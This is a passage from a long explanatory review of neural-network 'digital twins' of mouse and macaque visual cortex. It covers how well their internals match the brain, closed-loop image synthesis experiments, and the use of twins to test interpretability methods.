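| Twin: recurrent stage | 73% | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| Twin: final feature maps | 63% | 0.38 | 0.33 | 4.0 |
| Twin: predicted responses | 67% | 0.48 | 0.15 | 3.5 |
| Mouse retina | | | 0.07 | 13 |
| Mouse V1 | | | 0.14 | 41 |

The recurrent stage is about as tight as V1, but V1 has roughly 150 times as many crossings as that stage and about 12 times as many as the twin's predicted responses. Bertram and colleagues take this as a sign that V1 activity develops in more complex ways, and they call the model only a "partial digital twin" in its dynamics.

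Noise could account for some of the gap, since the recordings contain it and the twin's outputs do not. The researchers argue that the crossings come late in each trial, whereas noise alone should have scattered the paths earlier too. This argument is reasonable, but a more direct check would be to add realistic noise to the twin's outputs and count the crossings again. Tubularity is also a new measure with no established baseline, and the team applied it to only one model and a narrow set of stimuli.

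The similarity scores are hard to interpret for another reason. A score of 0.53 may not be low, because the V1 recordings came from other mice, and two real mice might not score much higher against each other. Lecture slides for a Stanford course, *Stanford CS375 Winter2026* (2026), propose a "NeuroAI Turing Test" that a model passes if its internal activity is as similar to a brain's as one brain's is to another's. The results also depend on the measure. On one of the four, which compares dynamics, the first convolutional layer scored slightly closer to V1 than the recurrent stage did, probably because repeating stripes make activity in that layer cycle.

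Training rewarded the model only for its final predictions, so it is unsurprising that the early layers differ from a retina. Bertram and colleagues suggest adding recurrence to the early layers and forcing the readouts to draw on fewer, more mixed features. Nobody yet knows whether a twin built that way would predict responses as accurately.

### Eight twins trained on the same recordings

If accurate prediction forced a network to work like V1, twins trained on the same data should become more alike internally as they became more accurate. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, from May 2026, tests this with eight twins of mouse V1, all trained on recordings from three mice running freely in an arena. Each twin processed the video frames with a different type of network, then passed the results to the same type of recurrent stage.

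The researchers froze each twin and fitted linear probes to its hidden activity. A linear probe is a classifier that uses only weighted sums of that activity, so a high score means the information is present in an easily readable form. A low score doesn't prove the information is missing, because the twin might encode it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

In one test, the probes had to sort striped patterns into eight orientations. Accuracy ranged from 41% to 78%, with 12.5% expected by chance. The clearest comparison is between a twin with a plain convolutional network and one with SqueezeNet, a compact image-recognition network:

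| | Plain convolutional network | SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with recorded responses | 0.527 | 0.533 |
| Detecting a briefly flashed target | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Identifying orientation | 0.776 | 0.614 |

These twins predict V1 equally well, yet a researcher who opened them to learn how V1 represents orientation could come away with different answers.

Prediction accuracy still correlated with performance on the probes across the eight twins, at 0.88 for detecting the target, 0.79 for orientation and 0.69 for the direction of moving dots. With only eight twins, the last correlation could be due to chance, and most of the twins were barely above guessing on that task.

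More accurate twins also came closer to V1 in how they spread activity across the population. The researchers broke the hidden activity into independent patterns, ranked them by how much variance each accounted for, and fitted

λ(*k*) ∝ *k*^(−α)

where λ(*k*) is the variance of the *k*th pattern. If α is 1, the tenth pattern has a tenth of the variance of the first, and if α is 2, it has a hundredth. Earlier recordings put α close to 1 in mouse V1, which means that many patterns carry a meaningful share of the activity. Every twin relied more heavily on its few largest patterns, but α was lower in the better predictors (a correlation of −0.81).

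This gives some support to the idea that as twins predict better, their internal workings will gradually become more like the cortex's. But the trend comes from a single family of models, and *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* cites a contrary result. Liscai and colleagues found that a twin could predict single neurons well even though the pattern of its outputs across the population differed from V1's. Making that pattern more like V1's made the predictions worse.

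### Anatomy in the readout weights

The best evidence that twins capture something real about the cortex comes from the MICrONS mouse, whose anatomy researchers had mapped in detail. Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a neuron's anatomy from its readout weights in the twin. They picked the right one of four visual areas 68% of the time, against 25% by chance, and the right one of 11 excitatory cell types 32% of the time, against 9% by chance. The classifiers learned from labelled neurons, but the twin had learned the weights without any anatomical information.

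The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work*, an essay on models of this kind, calls the results intriguing and takes them as a sign that researchers can link classes of neuron to the activity of whole populations. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* reports a similar result outside the cortex, from a twin of the nerve endings that carry signals from the eye into the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure. The positions that the twin's readouts learned lined up with the physical layout of the endings.

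These findings show that a twin preserves real differences between neurons, but they are much weaker evidence about how its core works. A neuron's readout weights summarise what it responds to, and neurons in different areas or of different types respond differently, so any accurate summary should carry some information about anatomy. A stronger test would compare equally accurate twins with different cores and see whether the readout weights from one core predicted anatomy better. Imaging noise may also contribute to the cell-type result, because noise increases with depth and different cell types tend to lie at different depths.

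The same reasoning applies to findings about wiring from the MICrONS twin, including the rule that similar neurons connect more often. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* adds that V1 neurons tend to tolerate more changes to an image than the neurons that send them input. In both cases, researchers used the twin to measure what each neuron responds to, so the conclusions depend on its outputs being right and would hold even if its inner workings were nothing like the cortex's.

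### Images that make models disagree

When two twins predict different responses from a neuron to the same image, an experimenter can show the animal that image and see which prediction is closer. Ordinary photographs are poor for this because good models mostly make similar predictions for them. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia, and other researchers therefore design images for which the models' predictions differ. Kriegeskorte and two groups of colleagues reviewed the approach in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* in August 2026 and explained it in the Zuckerman Institute's question-and-answer piece *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026).

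Golan and colleagues began with handwritten digits. To make an image that model A reads as a 3 and model B reads as a 7, they maximised

score = min{*p*A(3), 1 − *p*A(7), *p*B(7), 1 − *p*B(3)}

where *p*A(3) is the probability that model A assigns to the image containing a 3, and so on. If A gives 0.9 for a 3 and 0.1 for a 7, while B gives 0.8 for a 7 and 0.15 for a 3, the four terms are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85, so the score is 0.8. Taking the minimum means that the score is high only if both models are confident and they contradict each other. The researchers started from random noise, adjusted the pixels to raise the score, and counted an image as controversial if it reached 0.75. At least one of the models must then be wrong about it, whatever people see.

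To compare nine digit-recognition models, researchers showed 30 people 100 ordinary digits and 720 images designed to make two of the models disagree. Images designed to make two standard classifiers disagree usually looked meaningless to people, so both classifiers were wrong. The model that best matched human judgements learns what each digit looks like, rather than only how to tell the digits apart. In a similar experiment with 60 people and small photographs of objects, a model that combines both kinds of learning matched best, followed by adversarially trained networks. None of the models agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another.

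Standard classifiers predicted people's answers on the ordinary images better than the overall winners did. A different model would have ranked first on a benchmark built only from such images.

The method can also separate networks that differ only in their training. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compares six versions of one network as models of how different two faces look to people. Neither random pairs of faces nor systematically chosen ones produced a clear winner, but pairs designed to make the models disagree did. The winner was the version trained to recover the settings of the computer face model that generated each image. The researchers warn that scores on such images are useful for ranking models but not for judging how good a model is overall.

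All of these experiments used human judgements. With twins, a researcher could look for an image on which one predicts 10 spikes and another predicts 2, and then record the neuron's actual response. Good candidates would be the eight V1 twins and the V4 models that Ren and Bashivan found to be about equally accurate, though they often disagreed on particular images. The test would only identify the best of the models compared, and it cannot distinguish between networks that agree on every image, like the two edge detectors.

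### The debate over prediction and explanation

In November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, and Patrick Mineault, lead author of the NeuroAI roadmap. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), they debated whether a model that predicts brain activity well can also help explain how the brain produces it, and whether that would take a model of the body as well. The answer matters to several teams that are spending tens of millions of dollars on the idea that brain models, like language models, will keep improving with more data.

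A twin may predict cortex accurately without explaining it, because an explanation has to be much simpler than the thing it explains. *Why neural foundation models work* contrasts these models with Newton's laws, which can explain in simple terms why someone spinning on a chair speeds up when he pulls in his arms and legs. A model with a vast number of parameters may offer nothing so compact. The essay recalls a Jorge Luis Borges story in which cartographers draw a map as large as their empire, and nobody has any use for it. Ellie Pavlick similarly told The Brown Daily Herald that computer scientists know the mathematics of large AI models but still lack a "cognitive theory" of what they do.

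Another worry is that a model can predict well without learning the principle behind its data. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* argues that a model that has only memorised which inputs go with which outputs will never transfer an idea from one field to another, as neuroscientists did when they used a theory of decision-making from psychology to explain the firing of single neurons.

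A model can still help researchers find an explanation without being one itself. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) accepts that pretrained AI models were not built to explain the brain, but proposes that researchers disturb and modify them as biologists do with laboratory animals. A twin suits this well because researchers have full access to it, which is also how Bertram and colleagues found where the Stanford twin differs from the mouse. Critics are right that a trained twin does not come with an explanation. That is a reason to study its insides and check the results in animals, and it would count against twins only if nobody did the checking.

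Brunton and the neuroscientist John Tuthill made the case for considering the body in an earlier essay for The Transmitter, *Breaking the jar*. The essay describes a video of a dead trout that ripples in the current and then surges upstream towards a rock, moved entirely by the water acting on its body. A network trained to reproduce that swimming might learn a control system that no fish has. Brunton and Tuthill also object to treating vision as a one-way flow from the eye to the cortex. Most of the input to the relay station between them comes from sources other than the eye, including V1.

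The trout example is a better argument against models of movement than against models of V1, whose neurons don't drive muscles directly. Brunton and Tuthill also accept that researchers can learn a lot from studying one part of the nervous system alone, provided they eventually join the parts together. Wang and colleagues' twin receives the eye's position only as a fixed input, so nothing it computes can change where the eye points next. Such a twin could describe how V1 responds to each glimpse of an ambiguous object, but not how an animal decides to move for a better view.

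## Designing images on the twin and testing them in the animal

A twin can be badly wrong about unusual images, so its predictions about them must be tested in the animal. Closed-loop stimulus synthesis includes this test. Researchers record neurons, fit a twin, use it to design images for particular neurons, and then show the animal those images while recording the same neurons again, usually within days.

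### How the loop works

The usual goal is to find a neuron's most exciting image, the one the twin predicts will make it respond most strongly. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most* (2019), Walker, Sinz and colleagues did this with five mice. On the first day they recorded more than 2,000 V1 neurons in each mouse while showing it 5,000 photographs for half a second each, plus another 100 repeated ten times. They trained a convolutional twin and designed the images overnight, then showed these images to the same mouse over the following days.

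Designing an image is like training in reverse: the weights stay fixed and the algorithm adjusts the image. Starting from random noise, it calculates how much the predicted response would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the response, and repeats. This is called gradient ascent, and it aims for

*x*(best) = argmax *r*(*x*), subject to mean(*x*) = 0 and √mean(*x*²) = *c*

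where *x* is the list of pixel values measured from mid-grey, *r*(*x*) is the predicted response and *c* is the permitted contrast. A later study from the same group, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, enforces the limit at every step:

*x* ← *N*(*x* + *η* × *B*(∇*r*(*x*)))

Here ∇*r*(*x*) is the gradient, *B* blurs it, *η* sets the step size, and *N* rescales the image to a mean of 0 and a contrast of 0.25, a value based on the natural training images. The search took 1,000 steps. Walker and Sinz instead matched the images' brightness and contrast after the search.

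Without a contrast limit, the algorithm could raise the predicted response by increasing the contrast instead of finding a better pattern. Suppose a neuron adds up three pixels with weights −1, 2 and −1. The image (−1, 2, −1) gives a response of 6, and doubling every pixel value gives 12. At the original contrast, the image (−1.73, 1.73, 0) gives only 5.2, and no image gives more than 6. For a linear neuron like this one, the most exciting image at a given contrast has the same pattern as the neuron's weights.

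Gradient ascent also tends to fill the image with fine speckle. To limit this, both studies blurred during the search and averaged the predictions of four copies of the twin, each trained from a different random start. A pattern that excites all four copies is less likely to depend on a quirk of any single copy.

To find the same cells again, Walker and Sinz made a detailed three-dimensional scan of the tissue each day, matched cells by position, and confirmed that the matched cells responded similarly to the same photographs on different days. They also moved the screen so that the neurons' receptive fields fell near its centre.

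### Inception loops in mouse V1

Walker and Sinz tested 150 neurons in each mouse. Many of the designed images contained sharp corners, checkerboards or curved strokes instead of a Gabor, the soft-edged patch of stripes to which a V1 neuron should respond best according to the textbook account.

To check that the neurons preferred these images, the team compared them with several alternatives at the same brightness and contrast. These included the best image according to a linear version of the twin, the best Gabor, and the best of 5,000 new photographs, cropped to the same part of the scene. The team also tested that photograph uncropped.

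| Alternative image | Neurons tested | Designed image stronger on average | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best image from the linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best cropped photograph | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

Each neuron also tended to respond more to the image designed for it than to those designed for other neurons, so the algorithm had not merely found images that excite V1 in general.

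The comparisons favour the designed images somewhat more than they appear to. The twin also chose the best Gabor and the best photograph, so if its predictions for Gabors were wrong, the neuron might have preferred one the team never showed it. The last three comparisons come from a single mouse. The team also picked neurons for which the deep network outperformed the linear model by the widest margin, which favours cells with unusual preferences. The results show that some V1 neurons prefer complicated patterns, but not how common such neurons are.

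A most exciting image is also a poor summary of a neuron's behaviour. Walker and Sinz used each image as a simple filter to predict responses to ordinary photographs, and the linear model's image did better than the designed one. The designed image identifies a peak in the neuron's response but gives little information about how the response changes around that peak.

### Driving one site in V4 and quieting others

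Also in 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo at MIT designed images on a twin of V4 and tested them in three macaques. The twin's task-trained core came from an object-recognition network. MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* reports that they fitted the twin to five to 40 neurons at a time.

The first goal was to drive a chosen site as hard as possible. At 40 of 59 sites, the designed images drove more firing than any image of a real-world object, according to Science News' *An AI used art to control monkeys’ brain cells*, and they typically raised firing 39% above the site's highest response to such images. The second goal was harder, because the image had to excite one site while keeping the other recorded sites quiet. The designed images did this significantly better than real-world images at 25 of 33 sites.

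This control covers only the neurons the electrodes recorded. V4 contains millions of others, and an image that silences a few dozen recorded neighbours may excite many cells elsewhere.

The designed images drove neurons successfully, but the twin predicted responses to them much less accurately than responses to natural images. MIT News puts its accuracy at about 54% for the designed images and nearly 90% for natural ones, a gap that Ren and Bashivan later studied in the same recordings. The twin can drive a neuron without predicting its response accurately, because it only has to find changes to the image that raise the response. If the best photograph produces 45 spikes and the twin predicts 100 for a designed image, a real response of 60 counts as a success, even though the prediction is off by 40.

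### Evolving images without a model

Researchers can also find images that excite a neuron without having a model of it. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. They began with 40 lists that produced grey textures, showed each picture to a monkey for a tenth of a second, and counted the spikes from one site in IT.

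The ten lists that produced the most spikes went into the next generation unchanged. An algorithm made 30 more by mixing and mutating lists from the previous generation, favouring those with high spike counts. The researchers repeated this for up to 250 generations, which took one to three hours.

Responses to the evolving pictures rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments across six monkeys. Responses to the best evolved picture and the best natural image differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the evolved picture drew the stronger response in 24 of them. For one neuron, runs on different days all produced a brown shape topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. Among 2,550 natural images, the same neuron responded most strongly to monkeys' faces and torsos. A different site responded slightly more to photographs of an animal caretaker in a mask and gown.

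Evolving images using a real neuron's responses avoids errors in the twin, because each image's score is the neuron's actual response. But it can take hours to find one recording site's preferred image, and a new question about that site requires another experiment. With a twin, researchers can design images for hundreds of neurons overnight and keep asking new questions after the recording ends.

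The result of an evolution also depends on which pictures the generator can make. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, compared a generator that makes texture-like patterns with one that makes realistic pictures of objects. They ran both at once in 154 sessions with two macaques, and counted a run as successful if the neurons' firing rose significantly.

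| Area | Texture runs that succeeded | Object runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In posterior IT, the two searches typically ended with similar firing rates but very different pictures. At one site, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface, and the object generator produced a bird on grass whose neck had a similar curve. Wang and Ponce argue that the neurons responded to local features the pictures shared. The evidence is statistically clear but fairly weak. When they mapped which parts of each picture best accounted for the response, the two maps for the same site had a median correlation of only 0.13, compared with about zero for maps from different sites.

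### Different images that excite the same neuron

If very different images can excite a neuron equally, showing only the most exciting one leaves out much of what the neuron responds to. An invariance is a kind of change to an image that leaves a neuron's response high. Walker and Sinz had found that searches from different random starts reached the same image, and took this as a sign that their chosen neurons had few obvious invariances. But a search for the most exciting image will keep reaching the same one even if a continuous range of other images excites the neuron nearly as much.

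In 2026, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* searched for such ridges. The researchers recorded responses to 5,100 natural images in 14 mice and trained twins that reached a median normalized correlation of 0.71, or about half the explainable variance. For each chosen neuron they made 20 noisy copies of its most exciting image, then changed them to minimise

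*L* = (1/20) Σ max(0.85 − *r*ᵢ/*r*(best), 0) − *λ* × min *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

where *r*ᵢ is the predicted response to image *i*, *r*(best) is the predicted response to the most exciting image, and *d* is the distance between the pixels of two images. The first term penalizes any image that falls below 85% of the best response. An image at 80% incurs a penalty of 0.05 before averaging, while one at 90% incurs none. The second term rewards distance between the two most similar images in the set, which stops the algorithm from producing a few clusters of near-duplicates. For each neuron, the researchers used the largest *λ* that kept every image at 85% or above.

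They first tried the method on simulated neurons whose invariances they knew. It produced 20 nearly identical images for a simulated simple cell, which responds to stripes at an exact position. The images for a simulated complex cell, which tolerates a shift in the stripes, showed stripes in different positions. Most of the real neurons fell between these extremes.

The researchers then showed the varied images to eight of the mice and recorded 500 of the target neurons. On average, the images produced 75% of the response to the most exciting image, compared with the 85% the twin predicted. Part of the shortfall may come from the search. It made the images as different from each other as the 85% limit allowed, which favours images whose responses the twin overestimates.

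The most useful controls were images that were at least as close to the most exciting image, pixel by pixel, as the varied images were, but differed from it in other ways. Images changed in random directions produced only 55% of the response that the varied images did, and natural image patches produced 63%. So these neurons tolerate the particular changes found with the twin, rather than any change of that size. The mouse's visual system could also distinguish between the varied images. Using the activity of the V1 population, a simple classifier identified which of two varied images the mouse was viewing with about 80% accuracy, against 50% by chance.

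### One part tolerates change and another does not

For many neurons, the varied images had a common structure. One part of the receptive field needed a fixed pattern, while another responded to almost any piece of a particular texture. The researchers call this bipartite invariance. They tested it by building new images according to

image = *m*(variable) × texture + *m*(fixed) × most exciting image

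where each *m* is a mask that selects one part of the receptive field. Cutting the texture in a different place gives a new image. These images produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, while images that used texture across the whole receptive field produced only 31%. Both parts mattered. Blanking out the fixed part of the most exciting image reduced the response to 74%, and blanking out the variable part reduced it to 33%.

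Most of these tests used neurons that the twin predicted would be highly invariant, though the researchers report that the findings also held in a more random sample. Neuropixels recordings gave similar measures of invariance, so the invariance is unlikely to result from the microscope blurring together signals from neighbouring cells. The model is still simple, as it divides the receptive field into just two parts and covers only shifts in position.

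The researchers next used the twin to look for a possible purpose for the neurons' two parts. They ran more than a million crops from photographs of birds through it. Showing that many to a living mouse would have taken over ten days without a break. The crops that most excited a neuron in the twin were more likely than random ones to contain the edge of an object, and that edge tended to line up with the division between the neuron's two parts. In about three-quarters of neurons, the variable part also preferred finer detail than the fixed part. These neurons may help to separate objects from their backgrounds by differences in texture. This part of the study used only the twin, so the result is a prediction that still needs testing in mice.

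### The link to MICrONS wiring

Researchers could use the MICrONS data to investigate where this tolerance comes from. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who discovered simple and complex cells, proposed that a complex cell gets its tolerance by combining the signals of several simple cells. If something similar happens among V1's excitatory neurons, a neuron should be more invariant than the neurons that send it signals.

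The twin of the MICrONS mouse was trained on video, so the researchers fed it still images and trained a second, simpler network on its predictions. They checked this indirect method in three other mice. In 399 neurons, images designed with it evoked 80% of the response to the neurons' most exciting images. But the neurons' invariance scores from the indirect method correlated at only 0.46 with scores from a network trained directly on responses to still images.

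The analysis covered 19 source neurons and 706 connected pairs. On average, the invariance score rose by 0.16 from a source neuron to its target, compared with 0.14 from a source neuron to nearby neurons it could have connected to but did not. Less invariant source neurons also formed more synapses per millimetre of axon running alongside other cells' dendrites.

These two results may largely reflect the same effect. The targets were no more invariant on average than the unconnected neighbours, so the larger rise probably comes from less invariant neurons making more of the connections. The results fit Hubel and Wiesel's idea, but they are weak evidence for it because both only narrowly reached statistical significance and all 19 source neurons came from one mouse.

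### What a successful loop proves

When a neuron responds strongly to its designed image and weakly to well-matched alternatives, the twin's predictions for that neuron are accurate near that image. This is a harder test than predicting responses to new photographs, because few photographs come close to the designed image in predicted response. In the bipartite study, only 0.006% of 41 million natural image patches reached 85% of the predicted response to a neuron's most exciting image.

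An image designed on the twin may drive the real neuron strongly even though another image would drive it more. If the twin badly underestimates the neuron's response to that other image, gradient ascent on the twin will never find it. An evolution experiment on the same neuron might, because it doesn't use the twin's predictions.

The loop's value as evidence about mechanism is more disputed. Ed Connor, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins, told Science News that the V4 result "nails it in a way that will convince skeptics" that such networks process images much as primates do. That goes too far if it means that the two work the same way inside, because two networks with identical outputs have identical most exciting images, whatever their internal circuits. Ponce and colleagues also evoked strong responses from IT neurons without modelling them, so the ability to control a neuron is not by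 itself evidence of knowing how it works. DiCarlo made a more modest claim to MIT News: "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful".

The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* presents closed loops as a step from correlation towards causal evidence. Closed loops do provide causal evidence about an image's effect on a neuron, because the experimenter chooses the image. The review also suggests controlling one brain area with images and measuring the effect on another. The inference that the first area caused the effect is less secure. An image can reach V4, for example, only by changing activity in the retina and V1 as well, so any of the three could have caused a change measured elsewhere.

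### What experiments on twins have found, and what would bear on robustness

So far, experiments *in silico* have mostly shown what single neurons respond to. They have found complicated preferences and bipartite invariance in mice, and what suppresses neurons in monkeys. Karantzas and colleagues ran gradient ascent on twins of macaque V1 and V4 to find each neuron's most exciting image, then reversed it to find the least exciting one. They also screened more than a million naturalistic images for both. They focused on neurons that respond at least somewhat to most images, and found that many are selective for two features, one that raises their firing and one that lowers it.

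Of these findings, the invariance results are the most relevant to AI safety, because a robust vision system has to ignore changes that don't matter. The mouse twins also had data-driven cores, so their invariances can't have come from adversarial training, as those of some V4 twins might have. But a tolerant neuron doesn't make the whole system tolerant. Although each of the varied images strongly excited the target neuron, the V1 population still carried enough information to tell them apart. Some later stage must therefore separate the differences that matter from those that don't.

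Running the same experiment in IT would be more informative, but it would need a different definition of invariance. IT neurons often fire less when an object moves or changes size, yet they usually keep the same order of preference among objects, so the search would have to preserve that order instead of the size of the response. The most interesting changes, such as a new viewpoint or different lighting, are also hard to describe in pixels. The bipartite study suggests using realistic computer graphics, which let researchers control each change separately.

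Researchers can also run the same search on brains and artificial networks and look for differences. When Wang and Ponce evolved pictures for units in image-recognition networks, the texture generator produced stronger responses than the object generator at every layer they tested, including the last one, which classifies the object. Neurons in posterior IT responded about equally to both. Engineers could try to remove this difference, but nobody yet knows whether doing so would make a network harder to fool.

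Most of these loops have also run only once. Walker and Sinz suggested further passes to test images near the most exciting one, and the MIT team planned to improve its model with the responses to its designed images. Repeating the loop would let researchers train the twin on images whose responses it had predicted badly. If they also searched for small image changes that disrupt a response, they would begin to supply the recordings of responses to adversarial images that the NeuroAI roadmap says are missing. They would still need to train the twin on ordinary photographs, because Ren and Bashivan's readouts transferred poorly from designed patterns to objects.

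## Using twins to test interpretability methods

When researchers use an interpretability method to identify what a unit in a neural network detects, such as curves or mentions of rivers, they rarely have an independent answer to compare the result with. The unit's weights come from training, and there is no written record of its function.

### High scores for meaningless networks

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which are directions in the activity of many units at once. A popular tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite the activity *x* as

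*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

where each *d* is a candidate feature and only a few of the strengths *z* are above zero at any moment. A language model then reads the passages that activate a feature most and writes an explanation. To score the explanation, a language model uses it to judge which words in other passages activate the feature.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In the larger models, the random copies' features often scored about as well as the trained models' features. Many of the copies' features seemed to respond to just one or a few words. An explanation of such a feature can be correct without revealing anything the network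 learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values and left the language model unchanged. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour.

### What a twin adds

If an interpretability method indicates that one of a twin's outputs responds to vertical edges, an experimenter can test this by showing the animal vertical and horizontal edges and counting the matching cell's spikes. An explanation of a twin with random weights might score well on that twin, but there would be no reason to expect it to hold in the animal.

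Researchers can also partly check an interpretability method applied to a V1 twin against what is already known about V1. Physiologists have spent decades measuring which orientation, stripe width and contrast its neurons prefer, using simple patterns and no neural network. This knowledge is incomplete, since some V1 neurons prefer corners or checkerboards, but a method that missed orientation altogether would clearly have failed.

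These checks apply only to a twin's outputs. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* found that hidden units in its mouse twins had moderate orientation selectivity and responded most to fairly broad stripes, roughly like mouse V1 neurons. But hidden units don't correspond to individual neurons in the mouse, so an experimenter has no matching cell to record.

### Describing monkey neurons in words

*Letting the neural code speak*, from May 2026, is a large attempt to explain a twin's outputs automatically. It uses twins of macaque V1 and V4, and two Google models: Gemini 3.0 Pro, which handles text and images, and Imagen 4.0, which draws pictures from text. For each neuron, the procedure runs as follows:

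1. The twin predicts the neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs, and the researchers take the 15 with the highest predictions and the 15 with the lowest.
2. Gemini turns each photograph into a detailed paragraph.
3. Gemini reads the 15 paragraphs for one extreme and writes a short hypothesis about what they have in common.
4. From the hypothesis alone, Gemini writes 15 descriptions of new images, and Imagen draws them.
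5. The researchers rotate each image through a full circle, shift and resize it slightly, and keep the version with the most extreme predicted response.
6. They rank the best image's predicted response among those to the 1.2 million photographs.

Gemini compares paragraphs rather than pictures because current models are better at finding a common theme in many texts than in many images. The researchers checked the paragraphs by having Imagen recreate the photographs from them. The resulting pictures resembled their originals much more than they resembled random photographs.

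The study covers the 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons that the twins predicted well enough. It tests descriptions of what suppresses a neuron only on the 343 V1 neurons and 166 V4 neurons that respond at least somewhat to most images. The table gives the percentage of neurons whose image reached the extreme 5% or 1% of predicted responses. The baseline applies the same rotations and shifts to random photographs.

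| | Extreme 5%: from description | Extreme 5%: baseline | Extreme 1%: from description | Extreme 1%: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | 96.1 | 8.8 | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| V4, suppressing | 97.6 | 13.3 | 78.9 | 0.0 |
| V1, exciting | 96.1 | 8.1 | 80.6 | 0.7 |
| V1, suppressing | 56.6 | 23.5 | 47.8 | 4.0 |

The V4 descriptions combine shape, colour and texture. The hypothesis for one neuron was a glossy, high-contrast, eye-like form, and the images based on it showed round, shiny shapes with bright highlights. The twin's neuron responded across a wider range of background colours than the images included, so the images missed part of its behaviour.

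The baseline looks too weak. If a researcher drew 15 random photographs for a neuron and kept the best, the chance of it reaching the top 5% would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%, before any rotation. The reported 8.8% is therefore probably the rate for a typical random photograph, whereas the descriptions are scored by their best image. For the top 1%, the same calculation gives 14%. That is still far below 84.4%, so the descriptions clearly contain information about which images strongly activate the twin's outputs, but the top 1% result is better evidence of this than the top 5% result.

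Even the top 1% is a loose target, because it contains 12,000 of the photographs, while the hypothesis came from the top 15. A description could capture the general kind of image that strongly activates a neuron but miss what distinguishes the images that activate it most.

### Did the method recover orientation tuning?

The V1 descriptions mostly mention oriented edges, stripe width, and whether the feature is lighter or darker than its surroundings. *Letting the neural code speak* treats this as a check against ground truth, on the grounds that nobody gave the method any knowledge of visual neuroscience.

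The check is weaker than it sounds. The researchers asked Gemini for the orientation of the activating features and any consistent contrast with the background, so its answers were bound to mention both. The full-circle rotation supplied each neuron's preferred angle. A hypothesis of "vertical edge" for a neuron that prefers horizontal edges would score as well as the correct one, because the search would turn the image by 90 degrees.

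A proper test would compare the angle in each description with the angle measured from the cell's responses to stripes, and report the error in degrees. This would also address the possibility that Gemini already knows the textbook account of V1, because no textbook gives the preferred angle of a particular cell. The instructions already make Gemini less likely to use that knowledge by calling the neuron a unit "in a vision model".

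Descriptions of what suppresses V1 neurons failed for 43% of the cells tested. The researchers suggest this is because a single description can't cover the many ways an image can fail to suit a neuron, or because words and image generators handle precise angles and stripe widths badly.

They also tested whether the descriptions preserve which neurons resemble each other. For every pair of neurons, they compared the population's predicted responses to the photographs that most strongly activate each neuron, then repeated the comparison with images generated from the descriptions. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1. So the descriptions lose more of this similarity structure in V1, the area where physiologists have the best independent evidence about what neurons respond to.

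### No test reached the animal

Every score in the table is a prediction by the twin, because the researchers never showed the generated images to a monkey. They call experiments in animals "an essential next step". They have some grounds for confidence in the predictions, since similar twins have passed closed-loop tests and they excluded the worst-predicted neurons. But they kept neurons whose predicted and average responses had a correlation as low as 0.4, which corresponds to only 16% of the variance in those averages. Other V4 twins have also predicted responses much less accurately for synthetic images than for photographs.

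Scoring one network's output on another can also hide errors that the networks share. Gemini, Imagen and the network behind the V4 twin learned from overlapping collections of photographs. Features common in those photographs are easy for Gemini to name, for Imagen to draw and for the twin to respond to, so a description could score well on the twin and still be wrong about the monkey's neurons. The random photographs pass through the same twin, so shared bias can't explain the whole gap, but they can't show whether a description would hold for drawings, scientific images or other images that aren't ordinary photographs.

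Recording a real neuron's responses to the images would do much to show whether a description of it is correct, but would not by itself test the interpretability method. A description may correctly summarise the twin's output even though the real neuron does not respond to the images. In that case, the method worked and the twin was wrong. To distinguish the two kinds of failure, researchers need to score every description against both the twin's output and the real neuron's responses.

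### V4 models small enough to read

Describing in words what a neuron responds to doesn't explain how the response comes about. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, tried to explain this by simplifying the model itself. They alternated between recording from macaque V4 and retraining a large network, using the model to choose what to show next. The finished model had 60 million parameters, and Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* reports that it predicted responses over 30% better than competing models.

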